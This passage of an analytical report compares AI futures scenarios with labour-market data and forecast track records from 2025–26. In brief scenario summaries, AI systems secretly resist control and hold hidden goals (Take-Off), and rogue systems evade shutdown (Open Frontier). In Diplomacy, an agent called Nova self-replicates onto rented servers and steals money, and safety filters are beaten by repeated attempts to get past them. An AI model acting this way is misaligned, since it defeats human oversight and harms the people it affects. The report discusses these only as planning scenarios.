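| Slow Burn | Losses mostly in junior and routine roles | Public opposition limits use in health, education and justice | Defence generally keeps pace with attack | Rivalry and trade controls, but no major escalation |
| Open Frontier | Large layoffs in technology, finance and professional services | Cultural resistance deters some sensitive uses | Attackers generally outpace defenders | American and Chinese blocs; conflict in East Asia |
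| Augmented Growth | Unemployment stable; many new roles | Better diagnosis, treatment and access to care | AI mostly acts as intended; defences stop most large attacks | Allies share safety standards, with partial compliance |
| Transformation Economy | Unemployment at recession levels | Similar improvements, but shrinking tax revenue | AI mostly acts as intended; serious misuse persists | Britain depends heavily on the United States |
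| Take-Off | Unemployment above recession levels | New drugs arrive fast; the purpose of education is in doubt | The leading AI secretly resists control | An arms race as tense as the Cold War |

Two of the trajectories have two scenarios each, so a reader can compare scenarios with the same AI capability and see what other factors matter. In both pairs, labour displacement differs by two points. Open Frontier has much weaker AI than Augmented Growth but more labour displacement.

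None of the five scenarios combines very capable AI with slow adoption. Adoption never falls below 4 in the three scenarios with stronger AI, because the Government Office for Science generally assumes that better systems attract more use, though it acknowledges that law, culture or scarce computing power could prevent this. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this combination, so a department that uses only these five scenarios never tests its plans against the leading sceptical view.

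If an effect appears in both slow and fast scenarios, the scenario writers think it needs little further progress in AI. This is expert judgment rather than measurement, but comparing the exercises shows where the experts agree.

### Inequality and the social contract

Inequality widens in all four of the World Economic Forum's futures, including the two with slow progress. In Stalled Progress, companies short of skilled staff automate routine and entry-level work, and many displaced workers end up in lower-skilled, less protected jobs. Even in the Co-Pilot Economy, people without good education or digital access fall behind, although wage gaps narrow slightly among workers with medium and high skills.

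If AI progresses faster, most people may no longer be able to live from their work. The Government Office for Science describes the social contract as an exchange of labour for resources, and suggests that it may need replacing by 2040 in the Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios, but not in its other three scenarios. The stories written at Threshold 2030 ranged from modest unemployment with the weakest AI to 40 percent unemployment and a universal basic income with the strongest.

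Training may protect workers less than governments hope. Supercharged Progress is the World Economic Forum scenario in which education keeps up with rapidly improving AI. Its best-prepared workers earn large premiums, but wages still plummet in most sectors.

Who keeps control and who owns the technology matter more in the British scenarios. In Augmented Growth, laws, customs and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, and real wages grow at a rate last seen in the 2000s. In Transformation Economy, AI is equally capable, but only half of displaced workers find new jobs and much of the profit leaves the country. The computing shortage is a fragile protection, though, because building more data centres would end it.

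In Licensed Utopia, one ending of the Centre for Future Generations' Diplomacy scenario, a treaty imposes a 25 percent tax on licensed AI companies and distributes the money among member countries by population and need. Unemployment still rises where workers have little legal protection.

### Concentration of power

In the Big AI scenario, five American companies dominate even though AI progresses gradually and still needs human oversight. They dominate because training the best models costs billions and they control chips, cloud services and distribution.

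Both endings of Big AI share a history until early 2027. In Silicon Blackmail, European regulators clash with the American companies, which begin to suspend their services, and Europe has no substitute. In The Agent Economy, a European company trains a competitive model on European computers. One American company leaves, and Europe manages without it. The endings differ mainly in whether Europe owns an alternative, which depends partly on public investment made years earlier.

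Fast progress makes a lead in AI more valuable. In Take-Off, the United States government and its leading AI companies form a partnership that controls the best systems. The country's closest intelligence allies get limited access several months later, and the public gets it later still. A six-month delay would matter little in Slow Burn, but it matters in Take-Off because AI compresses decades of science into years.

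Spreading the technology more widely creates a security risk, because people can misuse models that nobody controls. Open Frontier scores 5 for distribution but only 2 for security. Concentration doesn't guarantee security either, since Take-Off scores 2 for distribution and 1 for security.

### Democracy and information

In Slow Burn, synthetic media are already routinely used to fabricate stories about major events, and hostile states use AI agents to persuade voters in conversation. In the Co-Pilot Economy, AI produces more content than people do, and readers turn to verified platforms and human intermediaries. The damage from fabricated news and automated persuasion therefore depends partly on whether trustworthy institutions survive.

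More capable AI could move political decisions away from elected officials. Threshold 2030 participants imagined that the strongest systems would largely write political agendas, leaving only critical decisions to humans. In the Age of Displacement, governments struggle to maintain democratic oversight because autonomous systems make key decisions.

The British scenarios are weakest on how democracies would respond. In Transformation Economy, mass protests break out and AI is the decisive political issue, yet the UK government does nothing because the scenarios leave out its actions. Leaving them out makes sense for testing policies, but the result is not believable, because a real government facing such protests might restrict automation, tax it or lose office.

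The Centre for Future Generations writes political reactions into its scenarios. In its Diplomacy scenario, a commercial AI agent called Nova copies itself onto rented servers while trying to make money for a user, and steals about $140,000 before the authorities stop it. Public alarm pushes governments into joint safety research and a temporary pause in releases. The scenario shows how a fairly small incident could change policy, but planners can't use it to compare action with inaction, because it already includes a government response.

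### Security and misuse

Slow Burn and Open Frontier assume the same capability but score 4 and 2 for security. In Slow Burn, AI helps defenders find and fix software flaws and write safer programs. In Open Frontier, states and criminal groups automate weeks-long hacking campaigns. Open-weight models contribute to the threat because they are hard to monitor and users can remove their safeguards. Misuse in a slow scenario therefore depends heavily on who can obtain powerful models.

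The exercises differ on whether weak AI could escape human control. In Open Frontier, rogue systems occasionally gather resources and evade shutdown, although AI still trails people at many kinds of thinking. The Centre for Future Generations discarded futures that combined slow AI research with unsolved control problems, reasoning that less capable systems pose less of this risk. The difference matters to planners deciding whether work on controlling AI can wait for signs of faster progress.

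Capable systems also need much more reliable safeguards. In Diplomacy, a company's filters detect 95 percent of attempts to make its new model ignore its restrictions. If attempts were independent, a group that tried 14 times would have a better than even chance of getting past the filters at least once. The company fears that one success could help terrorists build a biological weapon, so it calls for a pause in development.

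In Take-Off, progress is fast and hasty. The leading AI picked up hidden goals during training, and officials dismiss warnings because they fear losing to China. By contrast, Augmented Growth has the highest security score because earlier accidents prompted companies and governments to invest in safety.

### Relations between states

The United States and China compete even in scenarios where AI progress slows. The Government Office for Science suggests that a slowdown could help China overtake the United States, because China has more energy and manufacturing capacity. The World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* also mentions escalating rivalry as a risk in the Co-Pilot Economy scenario. In the Open Frontier scenario, conflict contributes to slow progress by interrupting the supply of chips.

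The Centre for Future Generations thinks that a full arms race requires AI that can automate AI research. It discarded every combination that had an arms race without such AI, because it thought governments would not otherwise make the technology a national security priority. This seems too strict, because governments can race toward something they only expect. In the Centre's own Arms Race scenario, America and China both launch huge state projects before superhuman AI exists, and China later acts on a projection that America will soon have it.

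In that scenario, China proposes a joint pause in military AI in July 2028, and the United States refuses because neither side could verify that the other had paused. In the Hot War ending, Chinese troops land on Taiwan a month later. Automated command systems then launch retaliatory strikes within seconds, faster than people can review them.

Better relations depend on technical discoveries as well as political will. Before the treaty in Licensed Utopia, researchers find a reliable way to detect deception inside AI models, which makes shared safety rules practical. In Augmented Growth, allies agree on standards but can't confirm that everyone follows them. The scenario still gets a 5 for cooperation, which indicates that the authors have low expectations.

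### Human agency

People lose some independence in every British scenario. In Slow Burn, many young people rely on AI companions for friendship, therapy and romance, and become less motivated to form human relationships. Even in Augmented Growth, arguably the most attractive of the five, many workers lose skills and struggle to do their jobs when an AI system fails.

People can also lose influence while AI does exactly what they ask. In Transformation Economy, managers still approve major decisions, but they override AI less and less. In Take-Off, they almost always approve recommendations that they barely understand. A law requiring a human signature would change little in either scenario, because managers already sign off on decisions. In Age of Displacement, companies let AI decide with little or no oversight, partly because they can't find qualified staff.

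These outcomes depend on habit as well as law. After the Nova incident in Diplomacy, millions of people choose to avoid AI and support businesses that guarantee human service. At Threshold 2030, participants expected that many people might struggle to find purpose if their jobs disappeared, a problem that oversight rules would not solve.

### Detail, probability and evidence

Detailed stories can seem more likely than they are. The Hot War ending needs at least five things to happen: the two governments launch secret AI projects, China steals American models, each side attacks the other's power supply, the United States rejects a pause, and China invades Taiwan. If each had an even chance given the ones before it, all five would have a probability of 1 in 32, or about 3 percent. A reader may still find this story more convincing than the general claim that AI rivalry could lead to war, even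 though that claim covers every route to war and must be at least as likely. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

Like the Government Office for Science, the Centre for Future Generations gives no probabilities for its scenarios. It considered including them but decided that they would distract from the choices leading to each outcome.

The Threshold 2030 participants based their forecasts on their own expectations about AI, not on the three levels they had been given. These forecasts were much milder than the stories, and included a 2 percent rise in global unemployment by 2030, 9 percent fewer programmers and a stable labour share. If the 2 percent means percentage points, unemployment starts at 5 percent, and the strongest AI would push it to 40 percent, an average forecast would imply less than a 6 percent chance of that outcome, even if weaker kinds of AI had no effect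 on jobs. This calculation is rough, since the 40 percent came from written stories and not from the whole group, but it suggests that few participants expected the most dramatic stories to come true by 2030.

Readers also cannot estimate a probability by counting scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations left out harmless open-weight models because they were less useful for its purpose, and the Government Office for Science added Augmented Growth partly to balance its set. Scenarios in a set can also agree because they share starting assumptions. The Government Office for Science lists continued growth in AI capability as a key finding, but even its lowest capability score assumed substantial growth.

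The social effects also have much less support than the modelled effects on wages and unemployment. The World Economic Forum calls the direction of its economic indicators "illustrative". The Centre for Future Generations published yearly estimates for only two quantities, the largest training run and the automation of AI research. It treated job loss as largely a result of how autonomous AI becomes, whereas in the economic model by Korinek and colleagues, job loss also depends on adoption, new tasks and the difficulty of changing jobs.

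In the British scenario Transformation Economy, unemployment cuts consumer spending so much that it cancels almost all the growth expected from AI. In Take-Off, unemployment is even higher, but luxury spending and investment keep growth at the level of the post-war boom. Both are possible, and the British investment boom in Take-Off could explain the difference. The scenarios lack a model, however, so nobody can tell how large that boom would have to be.

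But the narratives include events that the model by Korinek and colleagues leaves out, such as a collapse in consumer demand, wars, stolen software and protests. A planner who ignored these because nobody can quantify them would be assuming they don't matter.

### Testing plans against the stories

Defenders of the method reply that scenarios are meant to test plans, and that a scenario can do this without being likely. The Government Office for Science suggests three exercises in which officials can choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps it requires, test one policy against all five scenarios, or ask what an unexpected shock would do. One of its examples is that safety checks fail because nobody can evaluate a general system across all its uses.

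A hypothetical programme that retrains displaced office workers might be too large for Slow Burn, where few people need it, and suit Augmented Growth, where many new roles appear. In Transformation Economy there are too few jobs to retrain for, so the programme would leave many people without work and would have to be combined with income support. An official can learn this without knowing how likely any scenario is, but would need a probability to decide how much to spend on income support.

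Scenarios can also bring together people who rarely plan together. Partnership on AI's *Planning for more than one future* describes a workshop where people from AI companies, labour unions and civil society worked through two versions of 2030, based partly on the OECD's capability paths. The aim was to find recommendations that would work in more than one future.

Testing plans against scenarios can still produce only generic advice. The World Economic Forum used its four futures to identify "no-regret" strategies for businesses, which include starting small, aligning technology with hiring and training, and strengthening trust. Most companies could have reached these conclusions without scenarios. It would be more useful to identify a plan that works in the Co-Pilot Economy but fails in the Age of Displacement.

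The choice of scenarios also limits what a test can show. Britain's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the government's set by assuming that AI would become highly capable. It kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and left out the two scenarios in which progress slows. It then extended the remaining three further into the future and refined them through interviews with clinicians, regulators and AI specialists. These scenarios are good for finding where a health service might fail under rapid change, but they can't show whether the department would waste money by preparing for AI that arrives late.

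## How the scenarios compare with events so far

Britain's health department left out the slow scenarios, which makes more sense if AI has kept up with the fast ones so far. *AI 2027* is the easiest of the fast scenarios to check because it gives many figures for specific dates.

### Grading AI 2027

Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, graded its 2025 predictions in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They scored each quantity by its actual pace relative to the scenario, so 1 means it kept up and 0.5 means it moved half as fast. Averaged by category, the scores came to 58 to 66 percent of the predicted pace, depending on the kind of average. Their headline figure is roughly 65 percent.

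| Prediction | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The story came out in April 2025, and its takeoff runs from January to December 2027, or 21 to 32 months later. At 65 percent of that pace, the takeoff would begin after 32 months and end after 49, which is between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect slower growth in computing power and research staff, so their adjusted range is mid-2028 to mid-2030.

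The grade depends on choices such as how to weight the predictions and which version of the forecast to use. Averaging all 15 predictions equally would have given 75 percent, but Lifland and Kokotajlo thought this gave too much weight to computing power, which seven of the predictions concern. METR's time horizon was moving at 1.04 times the pace predicted by their forecasting model, but at 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph they had originally published, which contained an error.

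In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its grade to between 70 and 90 percent. Some of the rise may have come from dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, when SWE-bench scores fell well short. The project also admitted some clear misses. China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, as the scenario predicted for mid-2026, and poll results on how much AI was on the public's mind had barely changed.

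People who grade their own forecasts choose what to count and how to settle doubtful cases. This problem is worst for the speed-up that AI gives to AI research, which drives the whole scenario. Nobody outside the companies can observe it, so the graders had to estimate the actual speed-up as well as forecast it. They graded themselves fairly strictly here, concluding that they had overestimated the speed-up in early 2025 and that by the end of that year it had only reached the level they had assumed at the start. They published a spreadsheet of their grades so others can check them.

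Outsiders have graded a similar forecast, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says he was wrong to predict that secret algorithms would give the United States a lasting lead, because Chinese models were only three to six months behind. It leaves open whether AGI will arrive by 2027.

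A more basic limit on any grading of *AI 2027* is that the predictions checked so far cover the years before its takeoff, when the scenario looks much like a continuation of the trend. Someone who expected steady progress and no takeoff could have made many of the same predictions for 2025.

The story's figures for 2026 are a somewhat harder test. In the story, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, which is above the story's figure. But in September OpenAI was reportedly seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, below the valuation in the story.

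### Forecasters who expected too little

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred, while several expert panels predicted slower progress. The largest underestimate comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 subject experts and superforecasters made predictions about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts on 38 of the tournament's questions with the outcomes. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025. Across that question and three about written tests, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, compared with 24.6 percent from the experts.

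The next table adds two later forecasting exercises. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a panel's forecasts from late 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey that asked 421 people, most of them early in AI careers, to forecast AI progress by the end of 2025.

| Forecasters | Quantity | Median forecast | Result |
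|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Best score on hard LiveCodeBench Pro programming problems, 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
| 2025 survey | Cybench, a cybersecurity test | 62% | 82% |
| 2025 survey | OSWorld, a test of simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| 2025 survey | FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| 2025 survey | SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| 2025 survey | Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
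| 2025 survey | Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The expert panel had not expected a score of 33 percent on the programming problems until 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed. The test had only 15 problems, according to a reader's comment on the article, so 33 percent means five correct solutions.

The 2025 survey has a more mixed record. Half of its respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, yet they underestimated revenue by almost half. This was partly because the starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, and the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19 billion even from the correct figure.

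In the 2022 tournament, both groups were too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so the results above don't show that experts underestimate technology in general. Individual forecasters also didn't beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend, which supports using trend lines as a starting point for a scenario, at least over a few years.

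Accurate short-term forecasts are also weak evidence of who is right about the long term. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. The two groups could agree on next year's test scores but disagree about what those scores meant for real work.

### Britain's first scenarios for 2030

The UK Government Office for Science's 2023 scenarios have a similar problem. In the most cautious one, "AI Disappoints", AI in 2030 has only just moved beyond the generative AI of 2023, and investors are disappointed. Systems in 2026 were already more advanced than that. The Office gave no probabilities, so one outdated scenario doesn't make the whole set wrong, but a department using that scenario in 2026 would have been testing its plans against a future that no longer seemed possible.

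The 2026 edition raised this lower limit, added a fairly hopeful scenario called Augmented Growth, and treated job losses separately from AI adoption. In the 2023 scenario AI Disrupts the Workforce, businesses adopted capable but narrow systems and workers lost jobs as a result. American data support the separation, because nearly half of workers were using AI by 2026 without widespread job losses.

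### Young workers in exposed jobs

The clearest sign of an effect on employment is among early-career workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, which together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month, and sorted occupations into five groups by how much of their work a language model could affect.

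Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Among workers of all ages, employment grew by 4 percent in the most exposed group, compared with 6 percent across the sample.

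Total employment can stay healthy despite a gap this large because the gap affects few people. If young workers in exposed jobs were 3 percent of the workforce, a 19 percent shortfall would equal about 0.6 percent of all jobs, and some of those people would have found other work.

The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from layoffs. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Where AI mostly helps people do their own work, employment is flat or rising. Base pay has hardly adjusted, which resembles the versions of the 2030 model by Korinek and colleagues in which wages move slowly and most of the effect is on employment. The resemblance is loose because the model does not distinguish workers by age.

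Critics have proposed other causes. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates. Remote work is another possible cause, because people can do many of the exposed jobs from home, and an employer with a scattered team may prefer experienced staff who need less training. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with a classification of jobs that people can do remotely and separate data on remote work by occupation, and the gap remained. It also remained when they left out technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. Remote work would not obviously explain why the declines are concentrated where AI automates tasks.

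Other checks give less support to the AI explanation. The gap shrinks after adjusting for the education each occupation requires. This could mean that something else has hurt graduate jobs, or that AI is especially good at what people learn in formal education. Exposed and less exposed jobs had also followed different trends before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore present their findings as early descriptive signs and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

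The gap has also grown more slowly than the change in their headline number suggests. Their first version, in August 2025, reported a gap of 13 percent after adjusting for shocks to individual firms. On the simpler measure they now use, the gap rose from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026.

According to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, other studies have found that hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI weakened in the United States and Britain, starting in 2022. If the decline began before ChatGPT's release that November, ChatGPT can't have started it, although AI could have made it worse later.

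In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI about their use of chatbots, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They found no significant effect on either, and could rule out average effects larger than 1 or 2 percent. Users reported saving only about 3 percent of their working time, so a large effect would have been surprising.

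The Danish study compares people who use AI with people who don't, while the American one compares occupations. Both methods can give misleading results. Workers and firms that adopt AI may have been doing better anyway, and a firm that uses AI may take business from one that doesn't, so AI would affect both groups. The Danish data also end in 2024, before coding agents became common, and are less informative about people whom firms never hired.

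### Why the economic data fit every scenario

Korinek and colleagues describe AI's effects on the American labour market so far as relatively muted, with mixed evidence on starting wages. They say this could mean that the economy is on the modest path or that it is at the very beginning of a more extreme one.

Data from 2026 cannot decide between these readings because all three of their scenarios start from the same point in the middle of that year, with people using AI for 1.4 percent of all work. At the log gains per task of 0.30 to 0.45 from which the model starts, the productivity rule gives a total gain of

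0.6 × 0.014 × 0.30 ≈ 0.25 percent to 0.6 × 0.014 × 0.45 ≈ 0.4 percent.

That gain built up over several years. American productivity growth often changes by a percentage point or more from one year to the next, so an effect of this size would be almost impossible to see in national figures. The modest scenario would also be hard to detect in unemployment figures, because it raises the rate by only a tenth of a point by 2030, which is within the sampling error of the official monthly estimate.

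A rough calculation shows when the paths might separate. Suppose that the share of work done with AI grows at a constant rate from its level in mid-2026 to the level each scenario assumes for the start of 2030. (The model's own paths need not follow this curve.)

| Share of all work done with AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| End of 2027 | 2.2% | 3.5% | 5.2% |
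| End of 2028 | 3.0% | 6.5% | 12.5% |
| Start of 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |

If the log gain is 0.45 on both paths, AI would have raised productivity by a total of 0.6 percent on the modest path and 1.4 percent on the extreme one by the end of 2027. A recession or a revision of the statistics could hide that difference. A year later, the extreme path would have four times as much AI work as the modest one, which a good survey of workers should detect.

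### What to watch in 2027 and 2028

The most useful indicators are therefore those that change before national output does. The readings in the table are rough guides, not official thresholds. The first reading comes from the calculation above.

| Indicator | Latest reading | Slow path | Fast path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI, end of 2028 | 1.4% in mid-2026 | About 3% | 6% or more |
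| Gap in exposed jobs, ages 22 to 25 | 19% in June 2026 | Stable or shrinking | Wider, and spreading to older workers |
| Job losses in exposed occupations | Mostly through less hiring | Little change | Many more layoffs |
| Share of new hires at 15 top technology firms with up to a year's experience | 7% in late 2025 | Back toward 15%, as in 2023 | Well below 7% |
| Speed-up of coding at AI companies, end of 2027 | About 2 times | 3 times or less | About 10 times |
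| Yearly revenue growth of the leading AI company | 5- to 7-fold | Twofold or less | Fivefold or more |

The coding figures come from a simple model by the AI Futures Project. If u is the speed-up that AI gives to programmers, the model assumes that u − 1 doubles every d months:

u(t) = 1 + (u₀ − 1) · 2^(t/d).

In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated the current speed-up at 2 times and d at 5 months. With those values, the speed-up reaches about 10 times by the end of 2027 and 20 times by around May 2028. He thinks that at 20 times, a leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. If d were 10 months, the speed-up would reach 20 times in early 2030.

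Even the starting value is uncertain. Based on a METR study, Kokotajlo treats 1.04 times as roughly a lower bound, while Anthropic's staff reported about 4 times in April 2026. Separate calculations from revenue and from time horizons gave him similar dates. He finds that encouraging, although he and his colleagues chose the assumptions behind all three calculations and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

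The indicators may conflict. A large coding speed-up with little growth in AI's share of work would suggest that capability was advancing quickly but other firms were slow to use it. Rapid revenue growth with stable hiring would suggest that AI was mostly helping workers, or that most of the growth came from a few heavy users. If young people's employment fell further while their occupations hardly used AI, interest rates or another cause would become a more likely explanation.

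Hiring figures are especially easy to misread. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected the share of inexperienced hires to stay near 7 percent until 2040, and some panellists gave reasons unrelated to AI. A low figure in 2028 would therefore be weak evidence for a fast path on its own. Layoffs of experienced staff in jobs exposed to AI, while the rest of the economy was growing, would be stronger evidence.

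### Scenarios that change what they describe

Scenarios can also affect the indicators. An employer who reads that AI will soon do junior work may stop hiring juniors before AI can replace them, and students may avoid careers they expect to disappear. Some of the 19 percent gap could reflect such expectations. Payroll records can't separate them from the effects of AI in use, because both reduce the hiring of young people.

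Policymakers can respond to scenarios too. Marcus notes in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* that Vice President JD Vance claimed to have read the story. The story's co-authors have since moved into policy work. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a plan for a safer path, in July 2026 and proposals for American regulation in August. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September.

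A scenario could make the events it describes less likely or more likely. A frightening scenario may lead governments to slow AI down, which would prevent those events. It may also convince officials and investors that a race with China has begun and that second place is worthless, which would bring more money and less caution. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say in a footnote to *AI 2027* that they are not trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, but they can't control how others use the story. How much any scenario changed a decision is also hard to tell, because investors and officials were watching the same test scores and revenues as the scenario's writers.

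Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has assumed in its forecasts that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. That makes the forecasts harder to grade later, because if governments slow AI down and the predicted systems arrive late, graders will have to work out how much of the delay came from policy and how much from a mistaken forecast.
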